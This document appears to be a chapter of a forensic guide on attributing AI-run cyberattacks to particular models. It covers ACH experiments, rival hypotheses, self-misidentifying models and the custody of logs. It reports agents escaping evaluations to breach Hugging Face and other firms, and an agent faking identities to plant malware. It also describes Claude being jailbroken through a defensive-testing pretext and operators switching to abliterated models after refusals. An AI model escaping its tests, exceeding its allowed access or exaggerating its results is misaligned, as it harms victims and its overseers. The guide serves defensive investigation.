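Simple arithmetic improved the analysts' probabilities more than ACH did. Across both groups in the tribe experiment, the average error was 23 percentage points. Adjusting each analyst's four probabilities by the smallest amount that made them add up to 100 per cent reduced the error to 15 points, and dividing each probability by the analyst's total reduced it to 13. Averaging all 50 analysts' probabilities after the first adjustment reduced the error to 9 points. Most of the gain from averaging came from the first three analysts.

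These gains are smaller than they sound. Someone who ignored all the information and gave each tribe 25 per cent would have been off by 13.5 points. Someone who repeated the tribes' shares of the population would have been off by 9.5, almost matching the average of 50 trained professionals, though they would have named the wrong tribe as the most likely. Averaging random numbers also reduced the error, but it did not help rank the tribes correctly. Averaging more analysts' answers steadily improved the ranking, so those answers did contain some information.

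An attribution team can apply both corrections in a few minutes. Suppose three investigators in the hospital case separately estimate how likely each hypothesis is. In the table, the figure after each arrow is the investigator's original estimate divided by the sum of that investigator's estimates.

| | Direct | Resold | Local | Total before correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First investigator | 90 → 60 | 45 → 30 | 15 → 10 | 150 |
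| Second investigator | 60 → 48 | 50 → 40 | 15 → 12 | 125 |
| Third investigator | 40 → 40 | 40 → 40 | 20 → 20 | 100 |
| Average after correction | 49 | 37 | 14 | |

The team's estimate for Direct is 49 per cent, much lower than the first investigator's original 90 per cent. Team members should write down their estimates before discussing them, so that one confident colleague doesn't sway the others. They should probably also do this before filling in a matrix. Karvetski and Mandel describe an experiment in which people judged the same hypotheses before and after using ACH. The averaged judgements were more accurate before people used ACH, and the difference grew as more people's judgements were averaged.

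Both corrections have a weakness that matters for attribution. Dividing by the total works only if the true explanation is on the list. If the attacker used another company's model, dividing splits all the probability among three wrong answers, so the list needs an entry for "something else". Averaging removes only errors that differ from person to person, so if all three investigators believe the same forged session log, their average will be wrong too.

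Larger systems for pooling judgements also need careful testing. US intelligence agencies have run a prediction market, which combines forecasters' estimates of future events. Mandel (2019) advises scepticism about the claim that this market was more accurate than traditional analysis, although he has recommended that agencies look closely at pooling. He also questions whether any improvement came from pooling.

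A team might instead ask a language model to fill in the matrix. All these experiments tested people, so they don't show how well that would work. Software could apply one scoring rule to every row, which only one of the 25 ACH users did. But averaging ten runs of the same model would be less useful than averaging ten analysts if the runs all contained the same mistake. The tribe task would be a simple first test because its answer is easy to calculate, provided the task was not in the model's training data.

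### The matrix as a record

Even if ACH does not produce better answers, its defenders can argue that it lets others check the reasoning. Heuer recommended it for controversial issues partly because it leaves an audit trail. A record like this would be useful in a public accusation against an AI company, which will want to know what the investigators considered.

There is little experimental evidence for this. In the tribe experiment, nine of the 25 ACH users reached a conclusion that didn't match their own revised matrix. Anyone auditing those nine matrices would have been studying reasoning that the analysts had not followed, but could have noticed the mismatch, as the researchers did, and asked for an explanation. People can also leave a usable record without learning ACH. Of the 25 untrained analysts, 16 drew a matrix without being asked to, and all 16 whose working the researchers could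 compare with their conclusion had followed it.

ACH may work better when analysts record their reasoning in more detail. Dhami and colleagues describe an experiment with 20 students. Some used ordinary ACH, and others used a version that also prompted them for their premises and for critical questions about their arguments. The second group stated their assumptions more explicitly, and their reasoning was easier to repeat. It is unclear whether their conclusions were more accurate.

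None of the experiments described here directly tested whether the audit trail helps reviewers find errors. A direct test would give finished matrices to some independent reviewers and ordinary written reports to others, then compare how many errors each group found. For now, the case for the audit trail is mostly common sense, since a reader can dispute a rating, such as the double minus beside the session log, only if the analyst recorded it.

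### Planted evidence

None of these experiments planted a forged item and measured whether ACH users were harder to fool. The tribe experiment ruled out deception by telling participants that the captured man had taken a truth serum. In the battleship case, most of the evidence was reliable, and a later item contradicted an earlier one only three times. The graffiti task included doubtful informants but told participants how reliable each one was, whereas investigators get no such rating for a log that may be forged.

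The British experiment came closest, with a scenario that drew on the case for the Iraq war, which relied partly on fabrications by an informant code-named Curveball. The possibility of deception or dishonesty influenced participants' judgments of credibility more than any other factor. They were therefore thinking about deception, but this doesn't show that they could detect it. The version of ACH they used asked them to rate credibility but left those ratings out of the final scores.

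The graffiti task does, however, provide indirect evidence about how forgeries might affect a matrix. Some claims in the task came from an informant whose reliability nobody could judge and whose information was only "possibly true". Such a claim is about as likely to be false as true, so it should hardly favour either hypothesis. Karvetski and Mandel found that ACH users nevertheless gave weight to evidence with no diagnostic value. An investigator could do the same with the Heron comment by marking it as consistent with Heron because it contains the name, even if an attacker using another model would have been just as likely to put it there.

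Karvetski and Mandel also describe an experiment in which ACH users treated two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. Investigators could easily make the same mistake by treating the hospital's session log and command history as independent evidence.

Counting only inconsistencies may make analysts less responsive to changes in the credibility of evidence. In a test of 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets, researchers changed how credible the evidence was and checked whether participants changed their answers. Of the 41 who weighed evidence for and against each hypothesis, 40 changed their answers, compared with three of the nine who relied on inconsistent evidence alone. Nine people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result gives an attribution team another reason to use likelihoods,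 which can include the chance that someone forged a piece of evidence.

Analysts can also be biased about which evidence they suspect. Cheikes and colleagues describe a 1989 experiment in which army intelligence analysts, working in pairs, predicted which of three routes an enemy would take. The analysts gave too little weight to reports that contradicted their prediction, and sometimes dismissed them as deliberate deception. An investigator who already blames Northlake could reject its empty search as a cover-up while accepting the session log without question. The team should ask who could have faked each item, including those that support the explanation it favours.

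## Writing the list of rival explanations

When Hugging Face announced its break-in on 16 July 2026, it didn't know which model had carried it out. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentioned two possibilities, a "jailbroken" commercial model (one that the attacker had prompted into ignoring its safety rules) or an open-weight model with no restrictions. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own and had escaped from an internal test in which it had deliberately reduced their safeguards, so neither guess was right. Hugging Face never presented its guesses as a full list, but an analyst whose matrix had only those two columns would have reached the wrong answer however carefully they filled it in.

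### A standard set of hypotheses

The table lists nine starting hypotheses. "The named model" means the model the markers point to, such as Heron in the hospital case.

| Hypothesis | What happened | What investigators should expect to find |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The attacker used the named model through their own account with its developer | Matching prompts or usage in the developer's records |
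| Resold or stolen | The attacker used the named model through a cloud reseller or someone else's credentials | Records at the reseller but not the developer, or an attack that looks nothing like the account holder's normal use |
| Internal | Agents in a test or training run attacked a real system | No matching customer account; targets that make sense as part of a test; traces of the tester's own machines |
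| Lookalike | An open-weight, fine-tuned or distilled model resembled the named one or used its name | Similar text, perhaps with inconsistent names; no records at the named developer |
| Several | One controller used more than one model | Records at each provider that cover only some of the actions; changes in style or skill between stages |
| Planted | A different model did the work and someone added markers | Markers in places the attacker could edit, but not in records kept by others |
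| Human | People posed as an AI, perhaps with the help of ordinary scripts | No traffic to any model; pauses and typing corrections |
| Misread | The logs are wrong, or the analysts misunderstood them | Contradictions between logs that different organisations kept |
| Unlisted | The attacker used a model that nobody has put on the list | A poor fit with every listed model |

These are tendencies, and some findings fit several rows. The hospital matrix had a hypothesis called Local, in which the attacker ran an open-weight model. Here Local becomes two hypotheses, because the model may have written the comment crediting Heron by mistake (Lookalike), or someone may have added it on purpose (Planted).

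Investigators should keep "Resold or stolen" on the list even if the developer offers the model to very few customers. Jungco (2026) reported in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* that Anthropic was investigating a claim that outsiders had accessed Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model, through a vendor's systems.

Speed alone can't rule out the Human hypothesis. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events, far too many for someone typing by hand, but a person can issue thousands of commands with an ordinary script. Commands that adapt within seconds to an unexpected error are better evidence of a model, since a script can handle only what its author anticipated.

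The Hugging Face case is also an example of Several. OpenAI found that an internal research model carried out most of the intrusion and that GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part. Agents running on both models shared credentials and notes through an improvised message board, so one model could use a credential that the other had found. An analyst who correctly identified GPT-5.6 Sol from one session and attributed the whole intrusion to it would have been wrong about most of it.

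Early accounts of an incident can hide this. Breached.Company, an outlet that covered the case, first described a single agent at work over one weekend, then later corrected that description. Anyone who had accepted the first version would have had little reason to consider Several.

### Agents that escape from tests

Before July 2026, few investigators would have put Internal on their list. Since then, Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model got into a real organisation's systems from, or while interacting with, an outside company's test environment.

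Anthropic found them by searching the records of 141,006 test runs (Fortune, 2026). The earliest dated from April, but the company only started looking on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. Two of the three victims hadn't noticed anything, according to The State of AI.

The Hugging Face intrusion and Anthropic's three cases make four, not counting any of Meta's. Four is small compared with the 289 operations in the *AI Hacking Incidents* ledger, but not compared with the 25 in which the AI ran on its own. The Internal hypothesis should therefore start with a low probability in an ordinary fraud or extortion case, and a much higher one if a highly capable agent broke in without any obvious criminal purpose. OpenAI's agents, for example, were looking for the answers to their test.

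A provider may not know that its own agents are responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI found evidence of its own involvement only on 20 July. So if a provider says it has found nothing, investigators should ask whether it searched its research systems as well as its customer accounts.

The tester may also be an organisation other than the model's developer. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* describes a British safety evaluation in which agents using Anthropic and OpenAI models took unauthorised actions online. In such a case, the developer might find no matching test among its own.

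### Models that give the wrong name

A model's output can name the wrong developer even if no one intended to deceive. One possible cause is *distillation*, in which developers train a model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of another. The new model may learn the other model's name along with its skills.

*STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) tested how often 16 models misidentified themselves. The prompts hid the question of the model's identity in stories and puzzles. One prompt asked the model to imagine a museum exhibit about itself and complete the sentence "This creation was developed by". If a model avoided the question, the test software asked up to three follow-ups. Each model went through 120 conversations, or 90 if it couldn't read images.

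MiniMax-M2.5 directly claimed a false identity in 82 per cent of its conversations, while GPT-5.4-Nano, Grok-4.1-fast and Llama-3.3-70B almost never did. The false claims mostly named companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. An investigator who relies on a false claim will therefore most likely accuse one of the best-known providers.

The rate also varied greatly between versions, falling from 61 per cent for Kimi-K2.5 to 11 per cent for Kimi-K2.6, and from 74 per cent for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14 per cent for Qwen3.6-Plus. A rate measured on an earlier version may be badly wrong for the version the attacker used.

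These percentages don't measure how often a false name appears in attack code. Krishna and Jain designed their prompts to provoke mistakes, whereas an attacker has little reason to ask a model who made it. They also had another model judge the answers, and a manual check of some verdicts found that it did not consistently separate direct false claims from hedged ones. They treat the errors as a possible sign of distillation but say their evidence is only correlational.

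In an older experiment, *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found that about 26 per cent of 27 models misidentified themselves. The confused models' outputs had their own distinctive patterns, so the researchers attributed the errors to hallucination (a model making things up) rather than copying. This is good evidence against a rebranded copy but weaker evidence against distillation, because a model trained partly on another's outputs could still write differently.

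Whatever the cause, a model that misnames itself makes a marker less useful. In the hospital example, the comment crediting Heron had a likelihood ratio of 10, because it appeared in 20 per cent of Heron attacks and 2 per cent of others. Suppose an open-weight model credits Heron in 15 per cent of attacks. Against that rival, the ratio is only 20 / 15, or about 1.3.

Agents can also invent names to get a job done. Constantin (2026) reports in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* that one agent in the British evaluation faked identities to plant malware. A deliberately false name in the evidence therefore doesn't prove that a person planned a false flag.

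### Asking the questions in order

The nine hypotheses overlap as written. An attacker could use Heron through a stolen key to explore the hospital's network, use an open-weight model to write the malware, and then add a false comment to the code. "Resold or stolen" and "Several" would both be true, and the comment would make "Planted" look true as well.

Investigators can avoid this by asking a series of questions, each with answers that exclude one another. They start by checking whether the records are sound and whether an AI was involved at all, which deals with Misread and Human. They then ask:

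1. **Model.** Was it the named model alone, another listed model alone, more than one model, or an unlisted one? If it was another model, did the false name get there by accident or on purpose?
2. **Provider.** Did the developer serve the model, or was it a reseller, a hosting company, the attacker or someone else?
3. **Deployment.** Was it the attacker's own account, a stolen one, an internal test or something else?

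If there was more than one model, investigators answer the last two questions separately for each. A forged marker doesn't settle the first question, because the marker may still be accurate. An attacker who used Heron might still have typed in the comment by hand.

Each probability after the first is conditional on the answers above it. Suppose the hospital's investigators put the chance that the model was Heron alone at 70 per cent. If it was, they give 50 per cent to Northlake having served it, 40 per cent to the cloud company and 10 per cent to anyone else. If Northlake served it, they give 50 per cent to the attacker's own account, 30 per cent to a stolen account and 20 per cent to one of Northlake's tests.

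| Finding | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The model was Heron alone | | 70% |
| Northlake served it | 70% × 50% | 35% |
| The cloud company served it | 70% × 40% | 28% |
| Northlake served it through the attacker's own account | 35% × 50% | 17.5% |
| Northlake served it through a stolen account | 35% × 30% | 10.5% |
| Northlake served it in its own test | 35% × 20% | 7% |

These investigators can say that the model was probably Heron, but they can't yet name the provider, let alone the account.

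Asking the questions in order also keeps the total probability of resale from rising when that explanation is split between two cloud companies, because the two would share the 28 per cent.

Evidence doesn't have to arrive in this order. If Northlake finds an account whose prompts match the attack, the investigators may be able to answer all three questions at once, and they would then need to revise every row.

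### When the model may not be on the list

Outsiders can't list a model they have never heard of. The research model that did most of the work at Hugging Face was never intended for release, and an internal research model was responsible for one of Anthropic's three incidents. Two of these four cases therefore involved a model that no outsider could have listed. All four began in tests, where unreleased models are common, so the proportion among ordinary attacks is probably much lower.

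An invented example shows what can happen if investigators leave Unlisted out. They start by giving Heron a 45 per cent probability, two other models 20 per cent each and Unlisted 15 per cent. They then find an unusual technique in the attack. They estimate that the chance of seeing it is 2 per cent if the attacker used Heron, 1 per cent if the attacker used either of the other listed models and 10 per cent if the attacker used an unlisted one.

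| | Starting probability | Chance of the technique | Final probability | Final probability without Unlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 45% | 2% | 32% | 69% |
| Two other models together | 40% | 1% | 14% | 31% |
| Unlisted | 15% | 10% | 54% | |

Without Unlisted, Heron's probability starts at 45 / 85, or about 53 per cent. The technique raises it to 69 per cent, even though Heron would hardly ever use that technique, only because the other two models would use it even less often.

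The 10 per cent figure is the weak point, because nobody knows how an unknown model behaves and an analyst could choose a figure that makes Unlisted win every time. One safeguard is to estimate the figure from a varied group of known models and write it down before calculating the result.

The "unlisted" explanation should keep substantial weight if the attacker showed more skill than any released model has, or if the only evidence for the leading model is that the text looks similar. It also needs more weight if the investigators' comparison set is several months old. Its weight can fall to almost nothing once a provider finds prompts that match the attack in content and timing.

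### A theoretical limit on identifying models from text

Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle (2026), in *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?*, argue that text alone, even an unlimited amount, can't always identify the model that wrote it. They treat each model's possible outputs as a *formal language*, which is a set of strings (sequences of symbols). Attribution then means working out which language a sample of strings came from. If two models could each have produced every string in the sample, the sample can't rule out either model.

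The argument builds on *identification in the limit*, which E. Mark Gold introduced in 1967. A learner, which is a procedure for guessing, receives strings from an unknown language one at a time. The strings can come in any order, but each one in the language must eventually appear. The learner guesses the language after each string. It succeeds if, after finitely many strings, its guess is right and never changes again. It must succeed for every language on the list and every possible order.

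Cebrian and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with strings made only of the letter x. Language 1 contains only x, language 2 contains x and xx, language 3 adds xxx, and so on without end. One further language contains strings of every length. Suppose the longest string so far has seven x's. The source could be language 7, a later language or the unlimited one. A learner that always guesses the smallest language that fits will never settle on the unlimited one, even if it is the true source. If the learner instead switches to the unlimited language at some point, it will be wrong if the strings never get longer, and no rule avoids both mistakes.

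This problem arises only when the list is infinite. *Generation from Noisy Examples* (2025) summarises Gold's result that learners can identify the language in any finite family, but not in some simple infinite ones. Cebrian and colleagues apply the infinite case to AI by assuming that someone could fine-tune a model to produce any chosen set of texts and nothing else. That assumption is doubtful, because language models normally give at least a tiny probability to almost any text.

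Their new theorem takes the opposite, more realistic approach and considers just two models that can produce exactly the same strings but with different frequencies. In the example, model A produces an even number of x's half the time, while model B does so one time in six. An adversary chooses the order of the strings and shows each one once, starting with the shortest. The sequence is then identical for both models, so no learner can tell which is the source.

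The proof depends on that adversary. Investigators with a random sample could tell A from B by counting even and odd rows. An even row is three times as likely to come from A as from B, and an odd row is 0.6 times as likely. After ten even and ten odd rows, the odds favour A by (3 × 0.6)¹⁰, or about 357 to 1. Cebrian and colleagues concede that random sampling could reveal the difference. *Identification of Probabilities* (2017) likewise describes cases in which a learner can almost surely identify a probability distribution from an infinite list of candidates.

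Twenty random outputs can be more useful than an endless sequence that someone has arranged to hide how often each output occurs, so it is misleading of Cebrian and colleagues to call unlimited data "the most favorable setting for defenders". Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, draw the same contrast between Gold's worst case and theories that assume language models learn from the probabilities in their data.

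A real intrusion falls somewhere between the two. An attacker can easily edit a comment or a ransom note, but would find it much harder to arrange thousands of commands that the victim recorded as they arrived. Those commands still aren't a simple random sample, because they depend on a prompt and on agent software that the investigators may never see. Nearly any model might write the same one-line command to list the files in a folder, so that command has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and provides almost no information. Experiments are needed to measure how accurately longer samples identify a model.

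### How fast the list grows

Cebrian and colleagues also estimate how many models might be on the list. Their data, from a Stanford project called Ecosystem Graphs, covered 359 models and 112 datasets as of January 2025. They count each closed model once. They count each open model once in its original form and once more for every dataset that someone could use to fine-tune it:

candidates = closed models + open models × (1 + datasets)

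Five closed models, ten open models and twenty datasets would give 5 + 10 × 21, or 215 candidates. If people could also combine two datasets, there would be 2,115, and if they could combine up to three, there would be 13,515.

On the real data, the one-dataset count rose from around ten in 2019 to more than 30,000 by 2025, doubling about every 0.5 years. The doubling time falls to 0.36 years if people can combine up to two datasets and to 0.28 years if they can combine up to three.

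These are counts of possible combinations, and Cebrian and colleagues acknowledge that many of the models don't exist. Many that do exist couldn't run an intrusion, and two lightly fine-tuned copies of one model may be so similar that investigators only need to identify the original. But the counts leave out private datasets and models their developers have kept secret.

Evidence can still narrow a list of candidates that doubles twice a year. If 30,000 candidates are equally likely, evidence that favours one over each of the others by 30,000 to 1 would raise its probability to about 50 per cent. If the list doubled, evidence twice as strong would have the same effect. Text might not favour one candidate that strongly, but a genuine record of calls to Northlake's address would rule out almost all the others at once.

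In a single case, the main obstacle is access to every model's parameters, not computing power. Cebrian and colleagues estimate that, with that access and very efficient calculation, the Frontier supercomputer could compare 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) with every known model in about 1.3 seconds. Their figure of 200 years is for everything that US users generate in a year. No outsider could have compared the Hugging Face commands with a secret research model.

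Investigators solved that case without identifying the model from its text. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an account on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in at Hugging Face. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. Comparing these details left the companies with only one serious candidate for the provider, and OpenAI could use its own records to identify the models involved.

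This approach works only if a provider has records and is willing to search them. If the attacker ran an open-weight model on their own machine and investigators never seize that machine, the investigators may have little evidence except text and behaviour. The overlap between different models' outputs then becomes a serious problem, and investigators may have to name a family of models instead of a single one.

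## Judging logs and traces by who could have altered them

OpenAI and Hugging Face traced the July 2026 intrusion by comparing records each company had kept separately. The match was convincing because nobody could have produced it by editing one company's files. Two matching files on an attacker's own server would be much weaker evidence, since one person could have written both.

Investigators therefore need to know who could have altered each record and also who chose its contents, which is often someone else. The hospital in the invented case keeps a log of every request to its web server. The attacker can't easily edit that log, but it includes text that the attacker's software sent. If a request arrives labelled "Heron", the log is good evidence that the server received that label, but it is poor evidence that Heron was involved.

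### Who kept the record

| Who controlled the record | What it can show | What forging it takes | What is often missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker: files on a seized or exposed server | Prompts, commands, model names, account identifiers | Editing a file, although the result may then clash with other people's records | Anything the attacker deleted; proof of which provider answered |
| The victim: server and network logs | What happened to its systems, when, and from which address | Breaking into the logging system, or sending false text for it to record | The prompts, the provider and the account |
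| An uninvolved third party: a hosting company, storage service or public website | Connections, sign-ups and stored files, with independent times | Deceiving or breaking into another organisation | The content of encrypted traffic; anything older than the company's retention period |
| The provider: prompts, outputs, account and billing data | Which model and account produced which output | Dishonesty by the provider, or access to its systems | Prompts it deleted or never kept; what happened after the output left; who was using a stolen key |

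The classification depends on who controlled the record at the time, regardless of who owned the machine. An intruder who takes over a hospital server may be able to edit its logs, so those logs belong in the first row from then on, unless the hospital had already sent copies elsewhere.

Evidence from a separate custodian can help a great deal. The hospital's investigators had odds of 6 to 1 for Northlake (Direct) over the cloud company (Resold), but those odds depended on the session log from the seized server. A second file from the same server hardly changed them.

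Now suppose the company that rented out the server has its own traffic records, which show encrypted connections to Northlake's address during the attack. The chance of seeing those connections might be 95 per cent if the attacker used Northlake, and 10 per cent if the attacker used the cloud company and forged the log. The likelihood ratio is 9.5, so the odds that the attacker used Northlake rise from 6:1 to 57:1.

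The check can also weaken the case against Northlake. If the traffic records are complete and contain no such connections, the chance of that result might be 5 per cent under Direct and 90 per cent under Resold. The odds of Direct over Resold then fall to 1 to 3, and it becomes more likely that the session log was forged.

### Names, tags and addresses

| Trace | Who chooses its content | What could confirm it |
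|---|---|---|
| Username | Whoever opens the account | The site's sign-up and connection records |
| User-agent string | Whoever configures the software | A source address that the named company is known to use |
| Request tag | Whoever configures the software | The same tag in the provider's logs |
| Cloud address | The company that runs the network | That company's rental records |
| Prompt inside malware | The malware's author | The same prompt in the provider's records |
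| Key inside malware | The provider issues it and the author inserts it | Use of that key at the time of the attack |
| Agent session log | The agent software, until somebody edits the file | The victim's logs and the provider's usage data |
| Billing and account data | The provider, partly from what the customer typed | The payment company's records |

Anyone can make up a username, including one that names a model. This applies to the accounts in The Hacker News' *Thousands of OpenAI Agents Quietly Turned an Abandoned Wiki* (2026), which describes agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems on a German wiki.

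A user-agent string is a short text in a web request that names the software sending the request. A request tag is a label that software adds to help its operator sort or trace requests. The sender controls both, so they are useful as evidence mainly when the sender had no reason to think about them. Software often adds them automatically, and a careless operator leaves them in.

Even a genuine tag may identify only the software around the model. Claude Code normally runs on Anthropic's models, but the Chinese AI company DeepSeek publishes instructions for running Claude Code on its own models, according to the security company Penligent. An intrusion could therefore leave authentic traces of Claude Code even though no Claude model took part. Product names can also mislead. Google found that Xanthorox, which criminals marketed as an independent model, relied on commercial models whose safety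 rules someone had bypassed.

Addresses are harder to fake than labels, since the replies have to reach a machine the sender can use. But an address identifies only the last computer in the chain. If the agent software runs on a rented server, the victim sees that server's address, not the model provider's. The cloud company that owns the address can say who rented the server, or at least whose payment details the customer gave.

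Some agents run on the provider's own machines. The provider can then publish the addresses they use or sign their requests cryptographically, so a victim can check a label naming the provider. A missing signature doesn't rule out the provider's models, because thousands of other people's programs also use them.

### Keys, accounts and bills

Malware that calls a commercial model has to get past the provider's billing system, so it may contain an API key. HONESTCUE, a malware family that Google described, uses Google's Gemini API to generate code for the next stage of an attack. If investigators recover a key from such malware, the provider that issued the key can look up the account.

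The key alone is still weak evidence, since someone trying to frame another person could plant a stolen key. The provider should check whether anyone used the key at the time of the attack, and whether the prompts or the amount of text match. Matching use would show that the account was involved.

A log that ties an operation to an account wouldn't show that the account holder was responsible. Anthropic (2026) describes a hacktivist who attacked several victims using stolen API keys. SecurityBrief US reported a case from Google in which an intruder got into a victim's cloud account, switched on AI services and requested more computing capacity. The charges for those services would appear on the victim's bill.

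A sudden change in an account's working hours, addresses or volume of requests would suggest that a thief was using it. The account holder may have their own records to help check this. The Hacker News' *Securing Claude Code* (2026) describes an Anthropic interface that gives customers transcripts of Claude Code sessions. The interface doesn't cover settings on the user's computer or work done by other companies' models, so it would miss part of an intrusion that also used those models.

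### OALABS: the attacker's own files

In June 2026 a group of malware researchers received an attacker's complete working directory, which investigators rarely get. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* reports that an intruder had taken over a server belonging to a friend of the group and was using it to attack other organisations. The friend downloaded the intruder's files before cleaning the machine.

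The directory contained working copies of Claude Code and of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, along with the logs of more than 1,000 sessions. The logs held the attacker's prompts, the tools the agents used, the models' reasoning and the requests the safety systems had blocked. Other files documented breaches of at least 14 companies. Claude had done most of the work, often from prompts as vague as "recon this", according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026).

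*Lab Notes* (2026) explains that the attacker didn't have to turn anything on to create this record, because Claude Code writes a transcript of every session by default, with the time, exact command, output and number of tokens used. Researchers at Cisco Talos have collected a large set of similar prompt logs from computers where people ran such tools. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes an exposed attack server with traces of Claude Code and another agent program, OpenClaw.

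#### What the files support

The OALABS files are strong evidence that the attacker used AI, and they name the models as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex. An investigator should still check the settings to see where Claude Code sent its requests, because DeepSeek publishes instructions for using Claude Code with DeepSeek's models.

The Claude installation originally belonged to a software developer, who used it on a rented server to design websites. OALABS put the sessions in order and found that an intruder had broken into that server on 2 February 2026, then copied the whole installation to a machine under the attacker's control on 16 February. The developer's innocent projects and the later attacks were in the same set of logs. The attacker's directory also held other stolen copies of Claude in compressed folders, so the attacker probably stole installations regularly.

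An installation of this kind can contain the owner's login. SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026) notes that agents' local files may include access tokens and account identifiers. If the attacker kept using the developer's login, Anthropic's account records would lead investigators to the developer rather than the attacker. Investigators can correct that mistake by using the order of events in the logs.

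The evidence of the attacker's identity came from his own carelessness. He asked Claude to help edit a résumé containing his full name, location and education. Later, while investigating a possible break-in on one of his own machines, he confirmed his home IP address. OALABS concluded from these details and other evidence that he was probably a young man in Addis Ababa.

A résumé is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone who steals files may have many résumés that belong to other people. The home address makes it more convincing, but the attacker controlled the files that both came from.

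#### Could someone have planted them?

The attacker could have edited anything in the directory before the server's owner downloaded it. A complete forgery seems unlikely, though, because it would have required more than 1,000 consistent sessions, including months of dull website work, on a server whose owner might never have looked at them. A small change, such as adding the résumé request to one genuine session, would have been much easier.

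Records outside the attacker's control could settle much of this. If the session logs are genuine, the 14 companies should find the logged commands in their own systems at the logged times. The logs also contain nine policy blocks from Claude and one from Codex, so Anthropic and OpenAI could look for the same blocks in their own records. An attacker who could alter the local logs would have no ordinary way to alter the providers' records.

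The logs leave some questions unanswered even if every line is genuine. The attacker asked for estimates of the stolen data's value and ways to make money from it, but OALABS found no evidence in the logs that he made any.

### GTG-1002: the provider's word

Anthropic, the provider, had most of the evidence about the espionage campaign it calls GTG-1002, leaving outsiders with very little. It noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and investigated for ten days, banning accounts and notifying affected organisations and the authorities as it did so. It published its findings in November 2025 as *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*.

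According to that report, the attackers used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a few of them. They told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a security company. People chose the targets and approved a few important decisions, and Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Anthropic said with high confidence that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group.

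Anthropic's records are very good evidence for parts of the attribution, because a company that serves a model and stores the prompts can tell which model ran, on which accounts, and what the users asked for. Nobody else could have calculated what share of the work Claude did, since the victims saw only the commands that reached them.

Prompts and account data might help to identify a state, through the choice of targets or the addresses from which users logged in. But Anthropic published its conclusion about China without the evidence for it, so outsiders had to take the company's word.

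Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, criticised the report for giving no indicators of compromise, which are technical details, such as addresses, domain names and file signatures, that other organisations can search for in their own logs. With them, an independent firm might have found the same attackers at a victim that Anthropic didn't know about, or connected the attackers' servers to a known group.

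Anthropic had a partial excuse for withholding technical details, because the attackers relied mostly on common open-source tools, and the signature of a tool that thousands of people use would have helped nobody. That excuse is less convincing for addresses and domain names, although a continuing police investigation or the victims' privacy could justify withholding them.

Anthropic first stated in its report that Claude made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. Readers had no data to check either version. But Anthropic also reported that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. A company that only wanted to advertise its model would probably have left that out.

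An analyst could reasonably enter the Claude finding in a matrix as strong evidence and the China finding as one organisation's unsupported assessment, and the two shouldn't share a single "high confidence" rating.

### When the model's name is right and the story is wrong

In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment). Somebody had uploaded samples to VirusTotal, a service where people share suspicious files. The program contained prompts and sent them to gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which wrote the malicious scripts.

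The model name was correct. It was in instructions the program needed to work, so it is better evidence than a comment, which somebody can change without affecting what the program does.

Researchers at New York University recognised PromptLock as a prototype they had built to study how such ransomware might work. They had uploaded it to VirusTotal themselves during testing. ESET had suspected it was a proof of concept because it had seen no attacks. One of the prompts also included a Bitcoin address that appeared to belong to the currency's anonymous inventor, which someone seeking a ransom would be unlikely to use.

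OpenAI's records would not have helped here, because gpt-oss-20b can run on anyone's computer. VirusTotal, as a third party, could report when a file was uploaded and from which account. So the evidence that identified the model couldn't show whether an attack had taken place, which was the most important question.

#### exploit_agent and BOSSAI

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2026) covers exploit_agent, a system that turned newly published security fixes into attacks without a person involved. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, November 2026) reports that Google's researchers found the system on an exposed server, connected to several frontier models and some locally hosted ones. Those connections show which models the system could call, but not which of them wrote a given attack.

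One Russian comment in its configuration file was an instruction to the user to enter API keys there and not in a chat. With real keys from that file, each provider could have looked up an account. Google attributed the operation to Russian speakers because of such comments but didn't name a group or state (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). That restraint makes sense because anyone can write a comment in Russian.

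The second report, Acronis' *BOSSAI*, describes 12 AI agents that one operator in Taiwan used against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. Its summary identifies the models by type. Commercial models helped build the infrastructure but repeatedly refused to find or exploit weaknesses, and Chinese open-source models also refused. The operator then turned to locally run "abliterated" models, which are altered to stop them refusing.

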